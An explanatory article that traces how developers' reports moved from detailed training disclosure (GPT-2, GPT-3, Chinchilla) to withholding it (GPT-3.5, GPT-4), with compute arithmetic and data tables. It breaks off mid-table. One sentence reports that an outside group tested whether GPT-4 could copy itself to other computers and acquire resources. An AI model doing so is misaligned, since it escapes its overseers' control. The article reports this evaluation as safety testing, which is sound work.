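# How AI developers' reports stopped saying how their models are trained, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

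## What a report can say about how a model was trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The companies that build them publish a document with most new models. This document can describe both how the developer made the model and how the finished model behaves in tests. In 2020 a leading developer still wrote at length about how it made a model. Recent documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contain only a few general sentences about this, alongside long accounts of tests and risks. To judge what is missing, a reader needs to know roughly how a model is made and which facts about the process are useful.

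### How a developer makes a language model

Developers start by gathering web pages, books, computer code and other writing. They run a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically), take over datasets that others have compiled, buy licences, or have people or other models write new material. Much of this text is useless or unwanted, such as duplicates, spam and leftover page menus, so they filter it out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple filter, which kept only web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the forum's points for approval by other users. The karma was a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The filtered dataset contained 20.3 million documents.

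Software then splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and pretraining begins. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After billions or trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

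A model trained only to continue text may not answer a question or decline a dangerous request, so developers train it to do both in post-training. They may show the model answers that people have written, or ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training program rewards those that succeed. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with the older practice of showing the model each correct answer and the steps towards it, which requires a lot of human-annotated data.

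### Ten facts

A full account of these stages would contain ten facts. The middle column of the table gives adequate entries for an invented model.

| Fact | Adequate entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 10 billion | Estimate the memory and computing needed to run the model |
| Architecture | Transformer (the standard design), 32 layers, width 5,120 | Rebuild the model's structure; work out its size |
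| Token count | 200 billion, each used once | Compare the amount of training with that of other models |
| Named data sources | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), English Wikipedia, a named book collection | Search for copyrighted works and personal data |
| Data mixture | 70% web pages, 20% code, 10% books | See which subjects and languages dominate; rebuild the dataset |
| Filtering | Removal of duplicates, of non-English pages and of known test questions, with the tool for each | Check for test contamination; see whose writing dropped out |
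| Optimiser settings | Adam (a standard update rule), 100,000 steps of 2 million tokens, step-size schedule | Repeat the run |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), final run only | Estimate cost and energy |
| Hardware and duration | 100 chips of a named type for 3.5 days | Price the run; check the compute figure |
| Post-training method and data | 50,000 human-written answers, then reinforcement learning on named problem sets | Tell which behaviour the developer added after pretraining |

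To reproduce the run, a laboratory needs nearly everything in the table, as well as the data. A general reader would miss the optimiser line least, but a laboratory could hardly begin to repeat the experiment without the numbers in it. An optimiser is the rule for how far to move each parameter at each step. Kaplan and colleagues describe theirs in a few sentences. They used Adam for most models and trained for 250,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. The step size rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

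Facts about the training data matter to many more people. One use is checking for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares contamination to seeing the answers before an exam, since the score goes up and nobody can tell how much of it is skill. A reader who knows the sources and filters can at least ask whether a given test was available in those sources and whether the developer removed it.

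*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of pretraining documentation, collects further reasons for such documentation from earlier research. Removing duplicates reduces how much text a model repeats from memory. Researchers have extracted training examples, some containing personal information, from finished models. Some filters have removed a disproportionate share of text associated with minorities. Islam and Zaman also caution that a source's name is of little use by itself, since "Common Crawl" doesn't specify which pages the developer selected or how it altered them. Similarly, an author who wants to know whether a model trained on her novel needs the name of the book collection, because the word "books" in a data mixture doesn't identify the titles.

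Compute is the useful figure for estimating cost and energy. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on facts of this sort, includes invented sample answers to show how much precision it expects, and one significant figure is enough. In one sample answer, the developer converts compute to energy by dividing by 3.74 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, a factor for NVIDIA's A100 chip. For the model in the table, that gives about 3.2 megawatt-hours and, at the sample's 0.375 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the factor is specific to one chip in one mode of operation, so anyone who doesn't know the hardware has to guess it. Developers also need to state what a compute figure covers, because in the sample answers the total including experiments is fourteen times the compute of the final run.

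### The 6ND rule

Arithmetic ties three of the ten facts together. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute in FLOP, then

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from counting operations. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the reason in an appendix. The program must trace the error back to both the parameters and the intermediate values that pass between layers, and each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per token.

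For the invented model, N is 10 billion (10^10) and D is 200 billion (2 × 10^11), so C ≈ 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some documents use a larger unit, the petaflop-day, which equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. In that unit, the same run is about 139 petaflop-days.

This approximation leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The formulas that Kaplan and colleagues give imply that the ratio of omitted to counted computation is the context length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width. With a width of 5,120 and a context of 4,096 tokens, the ratio is about 7 per cent, which is small enough to ignore. With the same width and a context of 131,072 tokens, the omitted computation is more than twice the counted computation. Kaplan and colleagues also leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens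 into numbers, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cautions that this biases estimates for small models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 but adds terms for context length and vocabulary.

N should count only the parameters used on each token, which in some architectures is fewer than the total. D should count every token processed, including repeats. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) states the rule for training with essentially no repetition, where D equals the dataset size. In the standard run of Kaplan and colleagues, the steps and batch size multiply to 131 billion tokens, but the dataset held about 23 billion, so the models went through the text nearly six times. The rule also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model also uses compute to write trial answers that no token count includes.

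Within those limits, a reader can calculate any one of the quantities from the other two. Suppose the developer of the invented model publishes the compute and the number of tokens but not the size. Then N ≈ C/6D = 1.2 × 10^22 / (1.2 × 10^12) = 10 billion parameters. If the number of tokens is missing instead, D ≈ C/6N gives 200 billion tokens.

Readers can work out much less from a report that gives only one of the three figures. Compute alone fixes only the product of N and D, here 2 × 10^21. That fits a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, but it also fits one with 2 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The largest of these would need 25 times as much computing as the smallest for every token it writes, and the smallest would have been trained on 25 times as much text as the largest. A parameter count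 alone is no better, because it puts no limit on the data or the compute.

A reader can often calculate a missing figure from other lines of the table. A standard transformer's parameter count is about twelve times the number of layers times the square of the width, so 32 layers and a width of 5,120 give about 10 billion parameters. Compute can be estimated from the hardware and the duration. If each of the 100 chips sustains an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, three and a half days of training takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations. A developer that wants to conceal its model's size therefore has reason to omit the architecture too, and one that wants to conceal compute has reason to omit the chips and the dates, so these facts will probably disappear from reports in groups.

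### Four kinds of document

Where a reader should expect to find the ten facts depends on the document. A research paper is meant for other researchers, who want to test a claim or build on it. Before a journal or conference publishes the paper, independent experts review it and can ask for missing information. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review at *Nature*, its team clarified technical details in response, including the kinds of data the model was trained on, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A technical report often has the same headings and charts as a research paper, and engineers and researchers read it in much the same way. But the developer publishes it without independent reviewers who could ask for what is missing.

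*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages to accompany a released model. The card describes the model's intended uses, its limits, and its performance broken down by groups such as age or skin type. It was meant for software developers choosing a model, policymakers, and people whom the model's errors might affect. The proposed outline includes the training method and the training data. But the paper does not require developers to "reveal proprietary training techniques", and it notes that an account of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". In that case it asks for basic details on how groups of people are distributed in the data.

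A system card describes a model together with the product around it. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed it in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) as an overview of a system's components and how they interact. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), explains that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, and that a model card would not show this difference. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) bases the argument on risk, which arises throughout the chain from data to product. Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand system cards, and already worried that too much detail would help attackers.

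For language models, the system card has since become mainly a safety document. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on international security, defines it as a document that reports a model's intended uses, limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to the proceedings, a card has the advantage of showing what a model can do without research details that would help a rival reverse-engineer it, but outsiders have trouble verifying the contents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 fits this pattern, and its opening summary presents "a set of pre-deployment evaluations".

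It would be unfair, then, to criticise a system card for omitting optimiser settings if a technical report on the same model gives them. The criticism is stronger when the developer publishes only the card. A developer that replaces its technical report with a system card can leave out most of the ten facts and still follow every convention of system cards.

### Withheld, left out, or too vague to use

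A report can omit a fact in three ways. One is explicit withholding, where the developer states that it is keeping something back. The reader then knows that the omission was deliberate and, if the developer gives a reason, can test that reason against the evidence. Stanford CRFM awards a point for one such statement, that the developer's contracts forbid it to reveal what it pays for licensed data.

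Readers learn far less when a report omits something without saying so. If a report doesn't mention licensed books, the developer may have used none, used them but preferred not to say so, or thought the subject too uninteresting to include. Islam and Zaman therefore do not infer from an omission that a developer did not do something. The problem is worse when one model succeeds another. If the new report doesn't describe filtering, the developer may have kept the procedure from the previous report or replaced it, and the documents often don't show which.

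Vague statements are harder to spot than omissions because they appear where the fact should be. OpenAI wrote that the data processing for two of its models "includes rigorous filtering", and Stanford CRFM gave the sentence zero points because it lacked substance. It also gave zero for the size of the training data, on which it found no information, so readers can't distinguish the two cases from a total score. The example answer for filtering lists six steps in order, including removing duplicates, identifying the language of each text, and removing material that overlaps with the tests. A fair check for vagueness is whether a statement would be equally true of a competitor's model, as "rigorous filtering" and "publicly available data" would be.

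## GPT-2, GPT-3 and Chinchilla gave size, data and compute

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse of the larger ones. It still published the architecture of all four models and its method for collecting the training text. OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, mostly followed this practice for the next three years. They withheld their largest models, at least at first, but published papers that explained how other laboratories could build similar ones.

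### GPT-2

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues described models with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, and called only the largest GPT-2. They gave each model's number of layers and width. For the rest of the design, they referred to OpenAI's earlier GPT model and listed their changes: moving a normalisation step, scaling down some of the starting weights, enlarging the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens and doubling the context to 1,024 tokens.

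This is enough detail to find a mistake in GPT-2's reported parameter counts. For the smallest model, multiplying 12 by the number of layers and the square of the width gives 85 million parameters. The vocabulary adds 39 million, at 768 per token, and the 1,024 context positions add just under one million. The total is 124 million, but the reported count is 117 million. For the two middle models, the same calculation comes within a million of 355 million and 774 million, the sizes OpenAI later gave in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

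The training set was called WebText. Radford and colleagues first tried Common Crawl but found much of it unintelligible. They relied on human readers instead, collecting every outbound link on Reddit that had received at least three karma, 45 million in all. They extracted the text with the programs Dragnet and Newspaper, left out links from after December 2017, removed duplicates and did some "heuristic based cleaning". About 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. They also removed every Wikipedia page, since many tests draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have complicated the results. Kaplan and colleagues later used the same karma filter for a larger version of the dataset.

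Anyone with a crawler could follow most of these steps, but they wouldn't get quite the same dataset, because the paper doesn't give the cleaning rules and OpenAI kept the files. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the first release as the small model "sans datasets". Without the files, outsiders couldn't check for contamination themselves and had to rely on OpenAI's search. Radford and colleagues searched WebText and found *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in a reading test, so they reported their scores on a different part of that test.

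OpenAI described GPT-2's training run in much less detail than its data. It tuned the learning rate by hand for each model but didn't publish the values, and it didn't report the number of training tokens, the hardware or the compute. A year later, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI put the compute for GPT-2 at "tens of petaflop/s-days". By the 6ND rule, 10 petaflop/s-days would mean a little over 90 billion training tokens and 90 would mean more than 800 billion, so the figure gives only a very rough idea of the token count.

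OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it delayed the larger models because it worried people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest model in February and the second in May, and kept the two largest for later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the four releases took nine months, during which OpenAI studied the models itself and with outside partners. By the end it had found "minimal evidence of misuse" and published the full model. This is weak evidence for or against the delay. The fear might have been exaggerated, the delay might have worked, or nobody might have been able to recognise the misuse that did occur. Researchers argued about the policy, and some still recommend staged release.

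The fear of misuse explains why OpenAI withheld the parameters in 2019 but published the method. Someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse can do it with a downloaded model and a rented chip, but can do very little with a description of WebText. A rival laboratory has the staff and computers to train its own model, so the description is useful to it even without the parameters.

OpenAI had already warned that it would publish less. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI didn't list competition as a reason to publish less, but it did write that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the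 technology affects society, and a company with that aim has something to lose by helping its rivals. The reduction didn't come immediately. GPT-3, OpenAI's next large model, came with a fuller account of its training than GPT-2 had.

### GPT-3's tables

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes, each on 300 billion tokens, to see how performance grew with scale. The table below combines the paper's list of sizes with the figures from its appendix on compute.

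| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Batch (tokens) | Highest step size | Compute (petaflop-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 0.00060 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 0.00030 | 7.4 |
| Large | 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 0.00025 | 15.8 |
| XL | 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 0.00020 | 27.5 |
| 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 0.00016 | 55.2 |
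| 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 0.00012 | 139 |
| 13B | 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 0.00010 | 268 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 0.00006 | 3,640 |

The printed compute figure for the largest model matches 6ND. The appendix gives its size more exactly as 174.6 billion parameters, so 6ND is 6 × 1.746 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (about 3,640 petaflop-days). The seven smaller models together used about 515 petaflop-days, an eighth of the total for all eight. The table doesn't include failed runs or preliminary experiments.

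The table misprints the width of the 13-billion-parameter model as 5,140. The model has 40 attention heads (parallel units that divide the model's width among them) of 128 numbers each, so the width should be 5,120. That width gives 12.85 billion parameters, the figure given in the compute appendix.

The appendix also covers nine models from other laboratories, including Google's T5 and BERT. OpenAI could calculate their compute because the other laboratories had published their sizes and token counts. For T5, it adjusted for the fact that each token passes through only half of the parameters. OpenAI noted that the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters is almost ten times the size of Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, but both took about 50 petaflop-days to train because RoBERTa-Large was trained on far more tokens.

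A second table in the paper lists the sources of the training text. An epoch is one full pass through a source, and the number of epochs follows from the other columns:

epochs = share of training × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

For Common Crawl this is 0.60 × 300 billion ÷ 410 billion = 0.44, so training used less than half of that source. The last column below shows the result for every row.

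| Source | Tokens | Share of training | Epochs as printed | Epochs recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Rounding explains most of the differences, and why the shares add up to 101 per cent. It can't explain the difference for WebText2, the enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. Kaplan and colleagues, who first described WebText2, put it at about 23 billion tokens, and at that size the formula gives the reported 2.9 epochs. Perhaps OpenAI calculated the epochs before a later round of cleaning reduced the dataset to 19 billion tokens.

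The datasets' shares of the training differ greatly from their shares of the collected tokens. Wikipedia makes up 0.6 per cent of the tokens but 3 per cent of the training, and WebText2 rises from under 4 per cent to 22. OpenAI explained that it sampled text it considered better more often, and accepted a little overfitting (learning the particular text too closely) as a result. Without this table, people have misread the figures. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, gives GPT-3's training text as 570 gigabytes. OpenAI's paper gives that as the size of the filtered Common Crawl alone, most of which the model never saw.

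### Filtering, and an admitted error

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and reduced it to 570 gigabytes, a little over one per cent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the rule for choosing which pages to keep in an appendix. OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell good text (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books) from raw Common Crawl. It gave each page a score between 0 and 1. The program then drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the score.

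The appendix gives the setting of the distribution (α = 9), so readers can calculate a page's chance of surviving the filter from its score. A page with a score of s survives with probability (2 − s)^−9, which is 100 per cent for a score of 1, about 42 per cent for 0.9, under 3 per cent for 0.5 and one in 512 for 0. OpenAI wanted to keep a few pages that didn't resemble its reference texts. A critic who suspects that the filter dropped some group's writing can at least see that it favoured text like Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had approved of. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates with a named method, which cut the datasets by another 10 per cent on average.

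The paper also gives the optimiser settings. The learning rate rose over the first 375 million tokens, fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion tokens, and then stayed there. The batch size started at 32,000 tokens and grew over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens.

OpenAI also disclosed a failure that few readers would have discovered from the finished model. It had tried to delete test questions from the training text by searching for runs of 13 words that appeared in both, but a bug made the filter skip long documents such as books. By the time OpenAI noticed, it couldn't afford to train the model again. Instead, it published, for each test, the share of questions without any overlap and the score on those questions alone. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 29 per cent of the questions overlapped with the training text, and the score fell from 82.3 to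 79.3 when OpenAI left them out. It dropped several other tests from the paper because nearly all of their content was in the training data.

But the paper leaves out several facts. It doesn't identify the titles in Books1 and Books2, which it describes only as "two internet-based books corpora", though they supplied 16 per cent of the training tokens, or about 48 billion. OpenAI described how it made WebText2 but, as with the original WebText, didn't publish the files. It said that it trained the model on NVIDIA V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, but not how many chips it used or how long the training took. It described the architecture as GPT-2's with one change, that some layers use only nearby tokens, but didn't specify how near. A laboratory repeating the work would have had to guess that distance and assemble its own books, but it would have known the model's size, the number of training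 tokens, the mixture of data and nearly all of the settings.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind used what OpenAI had published. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models. They used the architecture from the GPT-2 paper with two modifications, and named both. They trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. They also published the usual table of layers, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, identified the hardware as Google's TPUv3 chips, and reported that one technique they had used to save memory reduced performance somewhat.

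Their dataset, MassiveText, had six parts. DeepMind used it again for Chinchilla in 2022 with slightly different proportions, and the two papers together give this picture:

| Source | Tokens | Share for Gopher | Share for Chinchilla | Epochs for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 48% | 45% | 1.24 |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% | 30% | 0.75 |
| C4 (filtered Common Crawl) | 182 billion | 10% | 10% | 0.77 |
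| News | 676 billion | 10% | 10% | 0.21 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 422 billion | 3% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% | 1% | 3.40 |

With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens as the total, the epoch formula reproduces the last column to within rounding. DeepMind chose Gopher's proportions by testing which mixture gave the best results on other tasks, so the table gives rivals the results of experiments they would otherwise have to pay for. But a copyright holder can learn as little from "Books" and "News" as from OpenAI's labels.

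A laboratory usually knows in advance how many chips it has and for how long. Chinchilla came out of the question of whether to use that compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways. They measured each model's loss, the average penalty for giving the true next token too little probability, so a lower loss is better.

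For the first analysis in the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. It then noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size and the best number of training tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text.

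The second analysis trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute levels, adjusting the number of tokens so that all runs at a level used the same compute. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters to learn from so much text, and very large ones because they had seen too little. The loss had a clear minimum in between, and fitting a parabola at each level gave the best size. The exponents were 0.49 for size and 0.51 for tokens.

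For the third they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. If the budget C = 6ND is fixed, making the model one per cent larger means training it on about one per cent less text. At the best balance the gain and the loss from such a change cancel, which happens when

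0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C to the power 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45. The paper gives 0.46, presumably from unrounded values, while the older rule gives 0.73.

The three analyses agree on the direction but much less on the numbers for very large models. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, they recommend 3.7 trillion, 4.3 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively, all at least twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. (The paper's compute figure for the 12 trillion estimate is too small by a factor of ten, as 6ND shows.)

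Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement with OpenAI largely to the step size, which normally falls over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through. A model stopped partway still has a large step size and does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made short runs look less effective than they were and pushed the recommendation towards larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had also worked mostly with much smaller models than DeepMind had. DeepMind could find the problem with the schedule because the OpenAI paper included it.

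DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent, Gopher 60.0 and GPT-3 43.9. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it also needed much less compute to run.

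Part of Chinchilla's margin over Gopher comes from changes other than the balance of size and text. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser, changed how it split text into tokens and stored some numbers more precisely. In a trial with 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and extra precision beat Gopher's setup at the same size. Chinchilla's compute budget, estimated as 6ND, was also about 17 per cent higher, and DeepMind compared only two models of this scale, each trained once. But under the old rule, a model a quarter of Gopher's size should have done much worse, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. In a separate test with a much smaller compute budget, a model of 2.8 billion parameters also beat one of 4.74 billion, which was close to the size the old rule recommended.

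### Why such a paper helps rivals

Before the Chinchilla paper, most developers had followed GPT-3 in how much data they used. The paper lists five large models, and three of them, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, were each trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion. By DeepMind's account, the laboratories had put too much of their compute into size and could have trained better models with the same amount.

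The published formula gives an idea of how much this was worth. For Gopher it predicts a loss of about 1.99, made up of a constant 1.69, a penalty of 0.052 for limited size and a penalty of 0.251 for too little text. The second penalty is nearly five times the first, so more parameters would hardly have helped. For Chinchilla the penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss is about 1.94. A model of Gopher's size would need some 750 billion tokens to reach that loss, which would take two and a half times Gopher's compute. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from models with at most about 16 billion parameters. Even so, a competitor that read the paper could save more than half the cost of its next large run without training 400 models itself.

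The chip company Cerebras reported in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best choice for its own models, which it had trained on a different dataset. To compare its results with DeepMind's, Cerebras estimated points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and fitted a curve through them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, with the warning that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model for millions of users may prefer a smaller one trained for longer.

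DeepMind seems to have been happy for others to use the work in 2022. The Chinchilla paper describes its methods as "easy to reproduce in new settings". But according to the model card, DeepMind researchers are the only intended users of Chinchilla, and the company won't make the model available to the public. As with GPT-2, the outsiders who benefited most from the publication were those who could afford to train a large model, in other words DeepMind's competitors. DeepMind had benefited in the same way from OpenAI's papers on GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling. Each laboratory gained from this exchange as long as the others kept publishing, but one that stopped publishing could still read everyone else's papers.

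### The paid API and GPT-3.5

OpenAI's original purpose was to make its findings public and free of royalties, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for its models, and Microsoft invested an initial $1 billion in return for a capped share of future profits. This shift toward business doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI later published less, because the GPT-3 paper, with all its tables, came out the following year and described training on Microsoft's machines.

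A more important change may have come in June 2020, when OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets the model's continuation back. OpenAI soon charged for it by the token. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, but it never released the parameters of GPT-3. An API is safer in one respect, because OpenAI can watch how people use the model and cut off those who abuse it, which it can't do with a downloaded copy. The API also turned the model into a product, so a competitor could now use the details of how it was made to undercut OpenAI's price.

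The API also limited what outsiders could learn directly about a model. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and see its architecture, but an API customer sees only the text it returns. This hardly mattered for GPT-3, because the paper had already given the figures, but for its successors OpenAI's own documents were the only direct source.

The first big gap in those documents is GPT-3.5, the series of models behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it published a short announcement instead of a technical report. OpenAI said it had built the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year on Microsoft's cloud computers. It outlined the post-training, in which people wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers, and compared this process to the one for InstructGPT, an earlier model it had described in a full paper. Elsewhere,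 OpenAI described the training data as a mix of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

On the ten facts, the announcement gave only a general account of the post-training and the name of a cloud provider. OpenAI gave no parameter count, number of tokens or compute, so readers can't use the 6ND rule to work out any of them. It named no data sources and gave no mixture. A reader might guess that GPT-3.5 was the size of GPT-3, that it followed Chinchilla's advice about data, or both, but couldn't confirm either guess from anything OpenAI published. OpenAI also didn't say that it was withholding the information, or why. It had predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but it didn't cite those concerns here. OpenAI first acknowledged withholding these kinds of facts in the GPT-4 report in March 2023, which also left them out.

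## GPT-4 withheld the training details and said so

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), 98 pages long with its system card, contains exam results, a method for forecasting a model's performance and a long account of risks. It omits the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the compute used, which OpenAI had published for GPT-3. OpenAI had left out the same facts for GPT-3.5 without comment. For GPT-4, it said it was withholding them and cited competition and safety as its reasons.

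### Two sentences about training

OpenAI uses two sentences in section 2 of the report to describe how it made GPT-4. The model is a "Transformer-style model" that learned to predict the next token from publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. In the next sentence, OpenAI states that the report gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar".

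The two sentences would be true of almost any large model of the time. "Transformer-style" covers GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but also designs in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. "Publicly available" covers most of the web, and OpenAI did not name any of the companies that licensed data to it. OpenAI added in the launch post that the data included correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies, which would be true of any large crawl of the web.

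The list of omissions is more useful, since readers can take the gaps as deliberate. But OpenAI justified the whole list with "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying which reason applied to which omission. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI withheld the number of layers for safety, for competitive advantage or for both. OpenAI also withheld the model's carbon footprint, as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, a Fortune article based on interviews with the people who built GPT-4.

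OpenAI planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It set no date and did not name the third parties. Their only role was to advise, so they would have had no duty to check anything or inform the public.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have named anyone who received the training details. The closest candidate is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources. OpenAI says it gave ARC access to early versions of the model, without the ability to fine-tune them, but doesn't mention sharing information about training. Fourteen months after the launch, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), its index entry for GPT-4, still gave zero for data size, data sources and compute, and quoted the sentence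 from section 2 as the explanation. It also gave zero for outside access to the training data. The index scores only public information, so OpenAI may have kept its promise through a confidential briefing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### What OpenAI did publish

The appendices and the system card say more about training than section 2 does. The table combines their details with those in the launch post and compares them with the ten facts a full account would include.

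| Fact | What OpenAI published about GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Nothing |
| Architecture | "Transformer-style"; accepts images as well as text |
| Token count | Nothing |
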